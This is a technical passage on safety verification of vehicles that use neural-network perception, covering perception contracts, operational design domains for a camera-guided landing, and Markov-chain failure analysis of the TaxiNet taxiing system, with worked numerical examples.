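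Worst-case reasoning is especially demanding when it applies one error bound to all conditions and assumes that errors are always as harmful as possible. Mitra and colleagues report that uniform bounds work in fairly stationary environments but become too restrictive as conditions vary. Real errors also aren't as harmful as possible at every instant, although they don't reliably cancel out.

Letting the bound vary with the state, as in the interval for the lane-keeping car, removes some unnecessary strictness without giving up the guarantee. Where that isn't enough, the engineer has to accept some probability of failure. According to Mitra and colleagues, a Pacti user can also attach a minimum probability to the system contract, and the tool then derives a perception contract that permits occasional errors, including some that lead to a violation.

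## Perception contracts that bound the error at each state

The interval of safe estimates for the lane-keeping car came from the controller side alone, so it doesn't depend on how good the network is. An engineer who already has a network can also measure its errors, and a perception contract combines both kinds of information. The contract M maps each true state s to a set M(s) of allowed estimates. This set must be large enough to contain what the real observer returns at s, and small enough that the vehicle stays safe for every estimate in it.

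### Two conditions and a short proof

Let E be a set of environment conditions, and let I be a set of states inside the safety limits. M is a perception contract for I and E if it meets two conditions:

- Conformance: for every state s in I and every condition e in E, the estimate h(g(s, e)) lies in M(s).
- Correctness: for every state s in I and every estimate ŝ in M(s), the next state f(s, π(ŝ)) lies in I.

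Together these requirements keep the vehicle in I, by the same induction as for the taxiing aircraft's region R. Whenever the vehicle is at a state s in I and the conditions are in E, conformance ensures that the estimate is in M(s), and correctness ensures that the next state is in I. A vehicle that starts in I therefore never passes the safety limits. If wind or a sloping road pushes the vehicle, correctness has to hold for every possible push. Correctness corresponds to the composition rule's premise about the controller side, and conformance to its premise about the observer.

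In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) prove the same result for a requirement that changes over time, such as a series of ever smaller boxes that an aircraft must pass through on its way to the runway. Conformance must hold at every state the real system can reach. The proof can start from a very crude overestimate of those states and then establish a much tighter region. The condition is therefore not circular, though they admit it looks that way because nobody knows the states before the proof.

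Suppose that, in tests, the lane-keeping car's network errs by up to 0.5 metres when the car is within 0.5 metres of the centre, and by up to 0.25 metres elsewhere in the safe region.

| True offset \|s\| (m) | Largest measured error (m) | Uniform bound (m) | Smallest value of 1.2 − \|s\| (m) | Worst next offset (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.3 = 0.875 |

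The network fails the uniform bound of 0.3 metres because of its errors near the centre, where they do the least harm. It satisfies the bound 1.2 − |s| everywhere, so the contract that allows errors up to that bound is correct. Every estimate in the tests conforms to this contract.

A narrower contract, which allows only errors as large as the measured ones, is also correct. It gives a slightly stronger guarantee, that the car ends every turn within 0.875 metres of the centre. But a single new image with an error of 0.26 metres near the edge would violate it, while the wider contract leaves a little room for larger errors. If the engineer only needs the car to stay in its lane, the wider contract is better, because extra width does no harm as long as the proof still goes through. The widest correct contract for a given I allows exactly the estimates that keep the vehicle in I. For the lane-keeping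 car, this is the weakest assumption described earlier. For a vehicle with several state variables, that set of estimates can have an awkward shape, so most methods use simpler sets.

### Fitting the centre to data and the size to the proof

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) use data to choose the position of each set and the safety requirement to choose its size. The method divides the region I into cells and treats each separately. A later version, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022), adds experiments.

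1. It runs the real perception system on labelled images from the cell and fits a linear function from the true values to the estimates. This function gives the centre of the set at each state. If the network consistently reads too far to the left in this cell, the centre moves left with it.
2. It searches for the unsafe estimate closest to the centre. A solver minimises the distance between the estimate and the centre, over all states in the cell and all estimates that would take the vehicle out of I. The controller and the equations of motion enter the problem as constraints.
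3. It sets the radius just below that distance. If the solver proves that no unsafe estimate exists, the radius is infinite.

We can do this by hand for the lane-keeping car. If the network has no bias, the centre is s. In the cell from 0.5 to 0.9 metres, the nearest unsafe estimate lies just below 2s − 1.2, at a distance of 1.2 − s. The smallest such distance in the cell is 0.3 metres, so that is the radius. In the cell within 0.5 metres of the lane centre, the radius is 0.7 metres. A single cell for the whole lane would give a radius of 0.3 metres everywhere, the same as the uniform bound.

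A bias can help or hurt, depending on its direction. If the network overestimates offsets in the outer cell by 0.2 metres, the car steers back harder, which increases the radius to 0.5, but if it underestimates them by the same amount, the radius shrinks to 0.1.

Contracts built this way are correct by construction for the mathematical model of the controller, but the software in the vehicle can differ slightly from that model. For example, the model's formula for an angle uses division, while the C program calls a library function that avoids division by zero. Hsieh and colleagues therefore also insert the contract into the C code in place of the camera and network, and verify the combined program with CBMC, a tool that checks C programs against stated properties.

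### A car, a crop robot and the estimates outside the contract

Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electric car that drives at 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in images of 512 by 256 pixels, and further processing turns them into a distance from the lane centre and a heading error. The contract covers positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and heading errors of up to 15 degrees. The images show roads with two, four and six lanes, in daylight and at dawn. For every cell, they collected at least 300 images and measured the share of actual estimates that satisfied the contract.

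With the finest division, 160 cells, the share exceeded 90 per cent in several cells. Coarser divisions gave lower shares, because a linear function fits the network less well over a large cell and the worst state in a cell determines the radius for the whole cell. Testing on the two-lane road alone raised the shares, since the estimates varied less.

The share fell close to zero around the centre of the lane, where the car is safest, because of the property Hsieh and colleagues chose to prove. It requires that the car's tracking error, a combined measure of its distance and heading errors, never grow from one turn to the next. For the made-up car without wind, the offset doesn't grow if |s − 0.5ŝ| ≤ |s|, which for a positive s means 0 ≤ ŝ ≤ 4s. At 5 centimetres from the centre, the estimate has to lie between 0 and 20 centimetres. At the centre, it has to be exactly zero, which no real network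 achieves.

Hsieh and colleagues confirmed this explanation in their earlier paper by changing the error measure. When the measure contained only the distance from the centre, the poor cells formed a band along the centre line, whatever the heading. When it was a weighted sum in which distance and heading can cancel, the poor cells formed a diagonal band where the two cancel. In the 2022 version, they also replaced the property with a weaker one, that the tracking error stays below a fixed limit of 1.27, and the poor cells around the centre disappeared.

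Under the weaker property, cells in two corners of the region still had a low share inside the contract. In those corners the car is far to one side and points away from the centre, so the states really are dangerous. A low share can therefore mean that the network is bad, that the car can barely recover from that state, or only that the engineer chose too strict a property, and the engineer needs a second property to distinguish these causes.

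The agricultural robot drives between two rows of plants and uses a different network, controller and set of motion equations. It hits the corn if it strays more than 0.38 metres from the middle, and its network becomes very inaccurate once the robot has turned more than 30 degrees. The images came from five simulated fields, three with corn and two with tobacco, at different stages of growth. The shares were again low where the tracking error is near zero and in two corners, and they were again higher with finer cells.

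Each share comes from a finite sample. Hsieh and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured share is likely to be from the true one. If n independent test images give a share p̂ inside the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 300 images and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.062, so a measured 95 per cent gives a lower bound of about 89 per cent. This confidence level applies to each cell separately. The simplest way to have 90 per cent confidence that the bounds hold for all 160 cells at once is to divide δ by 160, which increases the margin to 0.11.

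### Contracts from logical search and from counterexamples

A contract can use sets other than balls and cells that don't form a grid. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) synthesise contracts from both perception data and the safety requirement, again for a lane-tracking electric vehicle and a robot that follows crop rows. They report that the contracts generalise well to test images from monitoring the systems in operation. Mitra and colleagues describe the problem that both groups solve as an optimisation that maximises conformance to the collected data, with correctness as a fixed constraint. They add that solving for the two jointly gives more precise contracts than fitting the data first and then attempting a proof. Logical formulas, decision trees and small neural networks can all represent the resulting contract.

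Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia, in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, let the controller change as well. They record simulated drives, group the recorded states and estimates into clusters, and fit a linear model to each cluster. The combined model gives a range of possible estimates for each state. They then search for controller settings that are safe for every estimate in the range. The testing tool VerifAI tries to make the car fail in the full simulator with those settings. If it succeeds, they add the failed drives to the data and repeat the process with a model that allows a wider range of estimates.

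In one example, a car must brake for traffic cones around a broken-down vehicle, judging its distance from the cones by their size in the image. After the first round, VerifAI found failures easily. After the second, it found only a few, all with a broken-down vehicle similar in colour to the cones. After the third, it found none. A lane-keeping example took five rounds. Its final controller reacted almost eight times as strongly as the first to the heading error, which the car measures accurately, and somewhat less strongly to the distance, which it measures inaccurately.

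Searching for images that cause a crash helps find failures like those with similar colours, because a random sample might contain very few such images. The weakness is that the loop ends when the search finds no counterexample, even though one may still exist.

### Landing an aircraft by shrinking the set of conditions

So far we have taken the set E of environment conditions as given. If the network performs badly in some of those conditions, any contract that contains all its estimates may be too large to be correct. In the lane-keeping example, suppose a low sun raises the errors near the edge of the lane from 0.25 to 0.5 metres. The worst next offset becomes 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 1.0 metres, and the proof fails. If the engineer removes low sun from E, the proof succeeds again, and the remaining set can serve as an operational design domain.

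Li and colleagues automate this with an algorithm called DaRePC. Their main example is an aircraft that lands by camera. Its model has six state variables, three for position and one each for yaw, pitch and speed. A network finds known points of the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate every variable except speed. The planned approach starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends at 3 degrees. If the aircraft leaves the series of shrinking boxes around this path, it has to break off the landing, which is expensive.

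Two numbers describe the environment: the ambient light level, from 0.2 to 1.2, and the angle of the sun to the runway, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. The engineer must also name a nominal condition, here a light level of 1.0 and a sun angle of 0, in which landing is known to work from at least one starting state.

1. Draw random states and conditions, run the real perception code on the resulting images, and fit a contract. A regression gives the centre of the set at each state. A second regression gives a radius large enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates.
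2. Compute every state the aircraft could reach at each moment if its estimates may be anything the contract allows.
3. If all these states lie inside the boxes, stop. The contract is correct, and the current set of conditions is the domain.
4. If at some moment all of them lie outside the box, stop and report the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
5. If some lie inside and some outside, split the set of starting states in two. Remove conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, but always keep the nominal one. Fit a new contract, which is usually tighter because the worst conditions have gone, and return to step 2.

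Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops if two assumptions hold. The first is that the contract converges to the network's actual estimates under nominal conditions as the set of conditions shrinks towards the nominal one. The second is that the aircraft passes or fails with some margin, because a path that exactly touches the edge of a box could keep the algorithm splitting forever. To test the first assumption, they fitted contracts to 80,000 samples after zero, three and six rounds of shrinking. Each contract lay inside the one before, and all of them contained the network's estimate under nominal conditions.

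For starting positions in a box 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high, the algorithm found a correct contract after 12 rounds. The conditions that survived do not form a simple range:

- Many combinations with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15 dropped out.
- A patch with light between 0.95 and 1.1 and a sun angle between 0.25 and 0.4 radians (about 14 to 23 degrees) also dropped out, although the light there is close to nominal. Glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find its points.
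- With the sun at the same angles but light between only 0.4 and 0.6, perception is reliable, because the sun makes up for the weak ambient light.

An engineer testing one factor at a time would probably have missed both patches with the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians. A rule such as "land only in normal daylight" would have allowed landings in the glare and prohibited them in some dim conditions where landing works.

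Li and colleagues then tried a larger box of starting positions, with heights from 100 to 140 metres. The algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from it left the boxes. Shrinking the set of lighting conditions always keeps the nominal condition, so it cannot make a bad starting position safe.

They applied the same algorithm to a racing drone that flies through a series of gates. Its model has 12 state variables, and the conditions are fog and light level.

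| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Share of estimates the contract should contain | 90% | 70% |
| Rounds of shrinking | 12 | 23 |
| Share inside the contract, in the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Share inside the contract, in simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Runs inside the domain that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Runs outside the domain that broke it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

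The drone also does not fit the definition of a contract neatly, because its observer combines the current image with earlier ones. The same state and conditions can give different estimates depending on the route the drone took, and a map from states to sets cannot express that dependence. Li and colleagues sampled along the planned path to make the data resemble a real flight, so the contract is less informative about a drone that has strayed from the path.

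### A condition that brings the aircraft back

Besides requiring an aircraft to stay inside boxes, an engineer may want a guarantee that it will return to its path after drifting off. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) changes the correctness condition to provide this guarantee. It uses a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the aircraft is from its planned path, and requires V to decrease over time for every estimate in M(s), except inside a small target region around the path.

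The exception for the target region avoids the problem that Hsieh and colleagues had at the centre of the lane. In the lane-keeping example without wind, let V be |s| and let the target be the region within 0.5 metres of the centre. Outside the target, the network's error is at most 0.25 metres, so the next offset is at most 0.5|s| + 0.125. A car that starts 0.9 metres from the centre is within 0.575 metres after one turn and within about 0.41 metres after two. Inside the target, the network's error may be as large as 0.5 metres, so the offset can grow, but not beyond 0.5 metres.

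For the aircraft, V is half the squared distance from the planned position plus a term for the angles. The target region is V ≤ 6.48, which keeps the aircraft within 3.6 metres of the planned position. To check the condition, the algorithm divides the region of interest into a fine grid and uses CROWN, a tool originally for neural networks, to compute an upper limit on the rate of change of V in each cell. CROWN encloses each nonlinear step of a calculation between two straight lines and carries these bounds through to the result. If the upper limit is negative in every cell outside the target, the contract is correct. Otherwise the algorithm removes some conditions and learns a new contract, as DaRePC does. It no longer needs to follow the aircraft through time or split the starting states.

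The model again has six state variables, here position and three angles. The camera estimates only the position, because onboard instruments measure the angles directly. Li and colleagues used simulated images with the same ranges of light and sun angle as before, and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with changes in light and added snow. The algorithm found a contract and a domain for each set of images. The airport images make the test somewhat more realistic, though the snow and the changes in light are artificial.

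### What the proof covers and what the samples cover

Correctness is a theorem about M, the controller and the equations of motion, and it doesn't involve a camera. Conformance connects that theorem to the real vehicle, and in every example above the researchers measured it on samples. Hsieh's doctoral thesis, *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2023), presents sampling as a compromise, because it is usually infeasible to prove that a contract contains every output of a real camera and network.

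The definition requires every estimate to conform, but the measured shares of conforming estimates are well below 100 per cent. As with the error bounds for the taxiing aircraft, a small share of violations adds up over a run. In the landing simulations, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates conformed, leaving an average of about 14 violations per landing. The safety theorem therefore doesn't apply to a typical landing, even in the domain that the algorithm approved.

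Yet all 30 landings succeeded. One left the set of states that the contract predicted but stayed inside the boxes. One likely reason is that the aircraft moves only a short distance between images, so a single bad estimate has little effect before the next one corrects it. The worst-case calculation also allows the estimates to be as harmful as possible at every moment, which leaves some margin. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is part of the proof. The evidence that the aircraft can land safely despite contract violations comes from the 30 simulations, and 30 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of several per cent.

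The engineer also chooses what share of estimates a contract should contain. At 90 per cent, the fitted radius leaves out roughly the worst tenth of the errors. At 70 per cent, it leaves out roughly the worst three tenths, which makes the sets smaller and correctness easier to prove. Li and colleagues chose 70 per cent for the drone because its perception is so sensitive. I find this the least comfortable part of the method, because the proof gets easier where perception is worse. A reader who sees only that the drone's contract is "correct" would not know how many estimates it leaves out, so the share should always be reported with the correctness result.

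The 2025 paper has the same problem. Its theorem states that the algorithm returns a Lyapunov perception contract, which by definition contains every estimate, but the learning step is designed to produce a contract that contains only a chosen fraction of them.

Hoeffding's inequality requires that the contract be fixed before the test images are drawn. Hsieh and colleagues use a separate test set, but DaRePC fits the radius to the same samples it uses to count conformance. With 40,000 samples and simple regressions, the resulting error is probably small, but testing on fresh samples would remove the doubt.

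The share also depends on where the samples come from. For the same aircraft and contract, it was 92.4 per cent when states and conditions were sampled at random, but 98.6 per cent along simulated landings. Hsieh and colleagues therefore warn against reading such a share as the probability that the vehicle is safe.

Finally, an average over all conditions can hide poor results in one of them. If the 7.6 per cent of non-conforming estimates all came from one narrow band of sun angles, an aircraft landing in that band would get one bad estimate after another, rather than the occasional error it would get if they were spread evenly. Li and colleagues plot conformance separately for each part of the domain, which helps reveal such bands, at least among the conditions they varied.

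Even so, a measured contract is much better than a measured accuracy. It specifies how large an error is acceptable at each position, and engineers can test it with single labelled images, as with the local specifications for taxiing. Testing whole vehicles takes far more effort because accidents are rare. Hsieh's thesis cites an estimate that an autonomous car would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to show that its fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Checking single images against a contract doesn't require any accidents, but any fault in the model of the vehicle also affects the check.

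### A larger domain or a provable one

Adding environmental conditions to E may add estimates that the contract has to contain, but never removes any. A contract that conforms on a larger domain therefore also conforms on any smaller domain within it, but correctness gets harder to prove as the contract's sets of estimates grow. At some point the engineer has to choose between covering more weather and being able to prove correctness.

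Shrinking the domain removes some safe conditions. Two of the ten simulated landings outside the approved domain met the requirement. The algorithm removes whole blocks of conditions at a time, based on worst-case estimates that the network may never produce. Smaller blocks and better-fitting sets could keep some of the safe conditions, but they would require more samples and computing time.

The approved domain also has to be usable. A simulator sets light level and sun angle exactly, but a crew has to measure or predict them before starting an approach. An irregular region with a hole near the nominal light level is hard to turn into an instruction. A plain rectangle inside the region would be easier to follow but would exclude even more landings. The region also limits only the conditions that somebody chose to vary. Li and colleagues ran similar analyses for fog and rain, but a domain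 defined by light and sun angle sets no limit on standing water or worn paint.

When a proof fails, the engineer can retrain the network instead of removing a condition. The glare patch identifies exactly which images to use. Hsieh and colleagues likewise suggest using their maps of poor cells to improve the perception system and the controller, as well as to define the domain. If the retrained network has smaller errors in the glare, the next run of the algorithm may keep those conditions.

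Some estimates violate a contract even in conditions that designers do not want to exclude. A contract only divides estimates into allowed and forbidden ones, so a forbidden estimate that occurs once in a million images counts the same as one that occurs every second. To distinguish them, the model of the observer must include how often each error occurs.

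## Describing perception error by probabilities

A worst-case bound on perception error helps when it excludes the errors that could make the vehicle fail, but for some networks, any bound that covers their actual errors includes these too. In tests, TaxiNet estimated that the aircraft was in the centre of the taxiway for about a quarter of the images in which it was near the right-hand edge. A contract that contains all of TaxiNet's estimates has to allow that mistake, along with several wrong headings, and the most harmful sequence of allowed mistakes takes the aircraft off the taxiway. In such cases, an engineer can instead compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway during a run.

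### The taxiing aircraft as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a set of states together with the probabilities of moving from each state to every possible next state. The probabilities for each state add up to 1 and depend only on that state, not on how the system got there.

For their probabilistic study of the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the taxiway into five bands: one in the centre, and an inner and an outer band on each side. The headings and commands are the same as in the earlier three-band model. Each command again leads to one fixed next state, so only the estimates are random.

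The safety requirement becomes a query for the model checker PRISM:

P = ? [F (cte = −1)]

cte is the cross-track error, and a value of −1 means the aircraft has left the taxiway. F means "at some point in the future", so PRISM returns the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. A second query is for the probability that it turns by more than 35 degrees.

The calculation can run backward from the failure. Let xₙ(s) be the probability of leaving the taxiway within n moves from state s. Then x₀ is 1 for an aircraft that has already left and 0 for any other, and

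xₙ₊₁(s) = Σ p(s, s′) xₙ(s′),

where p(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum runs over all next states. "Ever" needs a time limit here. Every state in this model has some path to failure, so an aircraft that taxied forever would certainly fail in one way or the other. The model therefore stops after a chosen number of moves.

### Replacing the camera and network with counts

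The team's industrial partner supplied 11,108 taxiway images with known positions and headings. TaxiNet's mean absolute error on them is 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. These averages don't show which wrong command an error would trigger. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore sort the true values and the estimates into the model's classes and count how often each combination occurs. The following confusion matrix gives the counts for heading, with probabilities in brackets.

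| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Turned left | 2,101 | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| Turned right | 1,972 | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

Each probability is a count divided by its row total, such as 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675. Whenever the modelled aircraft points straight ahead, the chain draws an estimated heading using the three probabilities in the first row. These probabilities replace explicit models of the light, the concrete, the camera and the network's 24 layers. The size of the matrix depends only on the number of classes, and building it requires labelled images but no access to the network's internals.

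A second matrix covers the position. In the model's code, the centre band is 0, the inner and outer left bands are 1 and 3, and the inner and outer right bands are 2 and 4.

| True band | Images | Outer left | Inner left | Centre | Inner right | Outer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer left (3) | 398 | 25% | 36% | 38% | 0 | 0 |
| Inner left (1) | 2,693 | under 1% | 37% | 63% | under 1% | 0 |
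| Centre (0) | 4,084 | 0 | 1% | 84% | 15% | 0 |
| Inner right (2) | 3,304 | 0 | under 1% | 34% | 66% | under 1% |
| Outer right (4) | 629 | 0 | 0 | 24% | 40% | 36% |

TaxiNet almost never confuses left with right, but it tends to place an aircraft too close to the centre. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that it does best on the centre line because most of its training images came from aircraft following that line.

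### Three moves to the edge

The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, and needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the failure probabilities as curves, but the model they print is small enough to work through three moves by hand.

1. In the centre, the controller turns right if the estimate is "centre, turned left", or if it is a left band with any heading except "turned right". The probability is 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.979 = 0.266. The aircraft is now in the inner right band, turned right.
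2. It should turn left. It goes straight on instead if the estimate is "centre, straight", "left, turned right" or "right, turned left". The probability is 0.339 × 0.377 + 0.001 × 0.516 + 0.660 × 0.107 = 0.199. The aircraft is now in the outer right band, still turned right.
3. The same wrong command now takes it off the taxiway. The probability is 0.240 × 0.377 + 0.760 × 0.107 = 0.172.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.0091. The mirror-image path on the left has a probability below 0.0001, because TaxiNet recognises an aircraft turned left almost every time. The aircraft has a 0.91 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves. Its chance of turning too far is 1.71 per cent, nearly all of it from cases where the aircraft has already turned right and gets another command to turn right.

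Without a time limit, one of the two failures occurs after about 46 moves on average. As in the three-band model, a move lasts much longer than a camera frame.

### Rejecting suspicious images

Păsăreanu and colleagues then add a runtime guard that discards images on which TaxiNet is probably wrong. To build it, they ran TaxiNet on a separate set of 5,554 images and recorded the values in three of its layers. A decision-tree algorithm searched for combinations of values that occurred only when the position was off by more than 1 metre or the heading by more than 5 degrees. One rule, with eight conditions, matched 755 images, and TaxiNet made such an error on all of them.

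If an image matches a rule, the system rejects it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row it aborts, for example by handing over to the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1 per cent) match no rule and so pass the guard. The second version of the model uses a new pair of confusion matrices, counted from these images alone. The last three rows of the table below follow from the two printed models.

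| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean position error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
| Mean heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° |
| Correct band | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Correct heading class | 69.99% | 76% |
| Leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turns too far within three moves | 1.71% | 0.76% |
| Average number of moves before a failure | 46 | 87 |

With the guard, accuracy rises by only a few percentage points, but both failure probabilities fall by more than half. Much of the gain comes from aircraft turned right, whose heading TaxiNet now classifies correctly 63 per cent of the time instead of 52. The guard doesn't help in the inner right band, where the share of aircraft that TaxiNet wrongly places in the centre rises from 34 to 37 per cent.

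In the model, the guard hardly ever aborts a run, because that takes ten rejections in a row, which have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. This figure assumes that each image is rejected independently of the others. A second picture of the same wet concrete, taken a moment later, may well match the same rule, so a real aircraft would probably abort more often.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

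TaxiNet identifies the correct band in 62.39 per cent of all images, but in only 35.6 per cent of those from the outer right band, where a mistake matters most. Even that figure is a poor guide to safety, because TaxiNet returns the inner right band for a further 40 per cent of the outer right images, and the controller responds to both bands in the same way. The dangerous errors are the 24 per cent of outer right images in which TaxiNet places the aircraft in the centre.

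The overall figure also depends on how many test images come from each band. It averages the five rows, weighted by their numbers of images, and only 1,027 of the 11,108 images come from the outer bands. If each band had the same number of images, the same network would score 49.6 per cent. The aircraft would be no less safe, because the probabilities within each row would be the same.

Two networks with the same accuracy can lead to very different risks of the aircraft leaving the taxiway. Suppose retraining corrects 955 of TaxiNet's heading estimates, which raises its heading accuracy from 70.0 to 78.6 per cent. If these are the 955 mistakes on aircraft turned right, the chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves falls from 0.91 per cent to about 0.006 per cent. If they are 955 of the cases in which TaxiNet mistakes an aircraft pointing straight ahead for one turned left, the chance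 falls only to 0.52 per cent, which is almost a hundred times as high as in the first case.

### From counts to confidence intervals

A measured rate differs from the true one by chance, especially when a row contains few images. If a share p̂ of n independent images shows a certain error, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n).

For aircraft pointing straight ahead, p̂ = 0.675 and n = 7,035. The square root is 0.0056, so the interval runs from 0.664 to 0.686. For aircraft in the outer right band that TaxiNet places in the centre, p̂ = 0.240 and n = 629. The square root is 0.0170, so the interval runs from 0.207 to 0.273, three times as wide. Aircraft rarely come near the edge in ordinary taxiing, so the rates that matter most for safety are estimated from the least data. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many images.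 Stratified sampling, which Păsăreanu's slides suggest for rare events, can address the shortage by collecting a set number of images for each state.

The uncertainty carries over into the failure probability. If the rate in the outer right band varies between 0.207 and 0.273 and everything else stays fixed, the chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves varies between 0.87 and 0.96 per cent. The other rates are uncertain too, so Păsăreanu and colleagues use a tool called FACT to account for the uncertainty in all of them. FACT derives a formula for the failure probability in terms of the unknown rates, then finds its smallest and largest values when each rate can lie anywhere in its interval. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed intervals for the failure probability at confidence levels from 95 to 99 per cent, and these were narrower for the system with the guard.

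This step is slow. PRISM takes less than a tenth of a second for a run of 29 moves, whereas FACT could not get past three moves within two hours. The intervals should also widen steadily as the confidence level rises, but they did not for one query about aborting, where the probabilities are tiny. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect numerical problems in the optimiser.

An error that never occurred in the tests may still have a nonzero probability. TaxiNet placed none of the 398 aircraft from the outer left band on the right, but if the true rate of this error were 0.75 per cent, one test set of that size in twenty would still contain no examples of it. To keep the computation manageable, Păsăreanu and colleagues removed the transitions for unobserved errors from the models they gave to FACT. In the one case where they could compare, keeping these transitions made very little difference.

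### What the taxiing study assumes

Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the test images for each state are drawn independently from the fixed distribution. If most of the 629 images from the outer right band came from a few passes on the same sunny afternoon, they would carry much less information than 629 independent images. The interval above would then be too narrow, and it would apply only to sunny afternoons.

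Păsăreanu's slides describe two ways to handle unrepresentative data. The first is to treat the result as an average case, in which the system should at least be safe. The second, more ambitious way is to leave the error rates as unknowns and use the closed-loop system to derive which values they may take.

The model also treats the errors in position and heading as independent, so the calculation above multiplies their probabilities. This gives a 17.2 per cent chance of the fatal command in the outer right band. But the errors might not be independent, since glare, for example, might spoil both estimates in the same image. With the same two confusion matrices, the chance could be anything from zero to 34.7 per cent, depending on how often the two errors coincide. For this number, the independence assumption matters far more than the sampling error. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that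 a single matrix for the pair of estimates would be more precise. However, it would have a row for each of the 15 combinations of band and heading, and spreading the same images over more rows would widen the intervals.

Finally, the chain draws a new estimate for every move, although a real error may persist over many frames.

### A car approaching a pedestrian

The taxiing aircraft often gets a chance to recover from a mistake, but a car that must brake at full strength may not. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) studies a car on a road divided into 65 cells. The car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is waiting beside cell 57, and must not stop there otherwise. At each step, the car can change its speed by at most one cell per step.

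At each step, a classifier labels the roadside "pedestrian", "object" or "empty". The car brakes to stop at the right cell after "pedestrian", slows to one cell per step after "object", and speeds up after "empty". To build the Markov chain, the algorithm looks up where the controller would send the car for each state and possible label, and adds the label's probability to that transition. It builds a separate chain for each true situation at the roadside.

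In one illustrative confusion matrix, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with 2/15 and as an empty roadside with 3/15. A car that starts at ten cells per step needs all the available distance to stop, so it has to slow down at every one of ten steps. At the first nine, "object" works as well as "pedestrian". The last step needs "pedestrian", because after "object" the car keeps rolling at speed one. The probability of stopping in the right cell is therefore

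(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09.

Badithela and colleagues print 0.895 for this product, apparently with a misplaced decimal point. With a classifier that is right two times out of three, this car stops less than one time in ten. At lower starting speeds, the car can recover from a wrong label, so the probability of success rises.

Engineers often tune a safety-critical classifier for high recall, the share of real pedestrians that it finds. But raising recall usually lowers precision, the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. In the example, a car whose classifier has higher recall and lower precision stops more reliably for pedestrians, but it also stops more often when no one is there, which violates the other half of the requirement. Engineers therefore can't identify the better classifier for this car from either measure alone.

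Working backwards through the calculation gives an assumption about perception. If the fast car must stop with a probability of at least 99 per cent, and only the label "pedestrian" counts as a success, then the tenth power of the recall must be at least 0.99, so the recall must be at least 99.9 per cent. The probabilistic contracts from Pacti take a similar form. According to Mitra and colleagues, each is a confusion matrix, which an engineer can compare with the measured one.

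A single matrix for the car's whole approach is still too crude, because a pedestrian is harder to recognise at 50 metres than at 10. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, therefore compute a separate matrix for each distance interval. They ran the object detector YOLOv3 on nuScenes, a public set of labelled driving scenes. As the modelled car moves closer, the chain switches to the next matrix.

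Badithela and colleagues also change what the confusion matrix counts. An ordinary matrix counts objects, so every missed pedestrian is an error. The new matrix has a row for each combination of facts that the planner uses, such as "there is a pedestrian and no other obstacle". Suppose two pedestrians are waiting and the detector finds each with probability 2/3, independently of the other. It finds both only 44 per cent of the time, but it finds at least one 89 per cent of the time, and one is enough to make the car stop. Counting objects is needlessly pessimistic here. Badithela and colleagues report that using distances and these facts makes the analysis less conservative.

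This requires data for more rows. Five kinds of object give 32 combinations, and ten distance intervals bring the total to 320 rows. The method also assumes a static scene and perfect knowledge of where each object is. The matrix leaves out detections that match no labelled object, on the grounds that unlabelled objects are irrelevant. But a falsely detected pedestrian can still make the car brake, so the omission probably leads the method to underestimate how often the car stops needlessly.

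### Widening the rates

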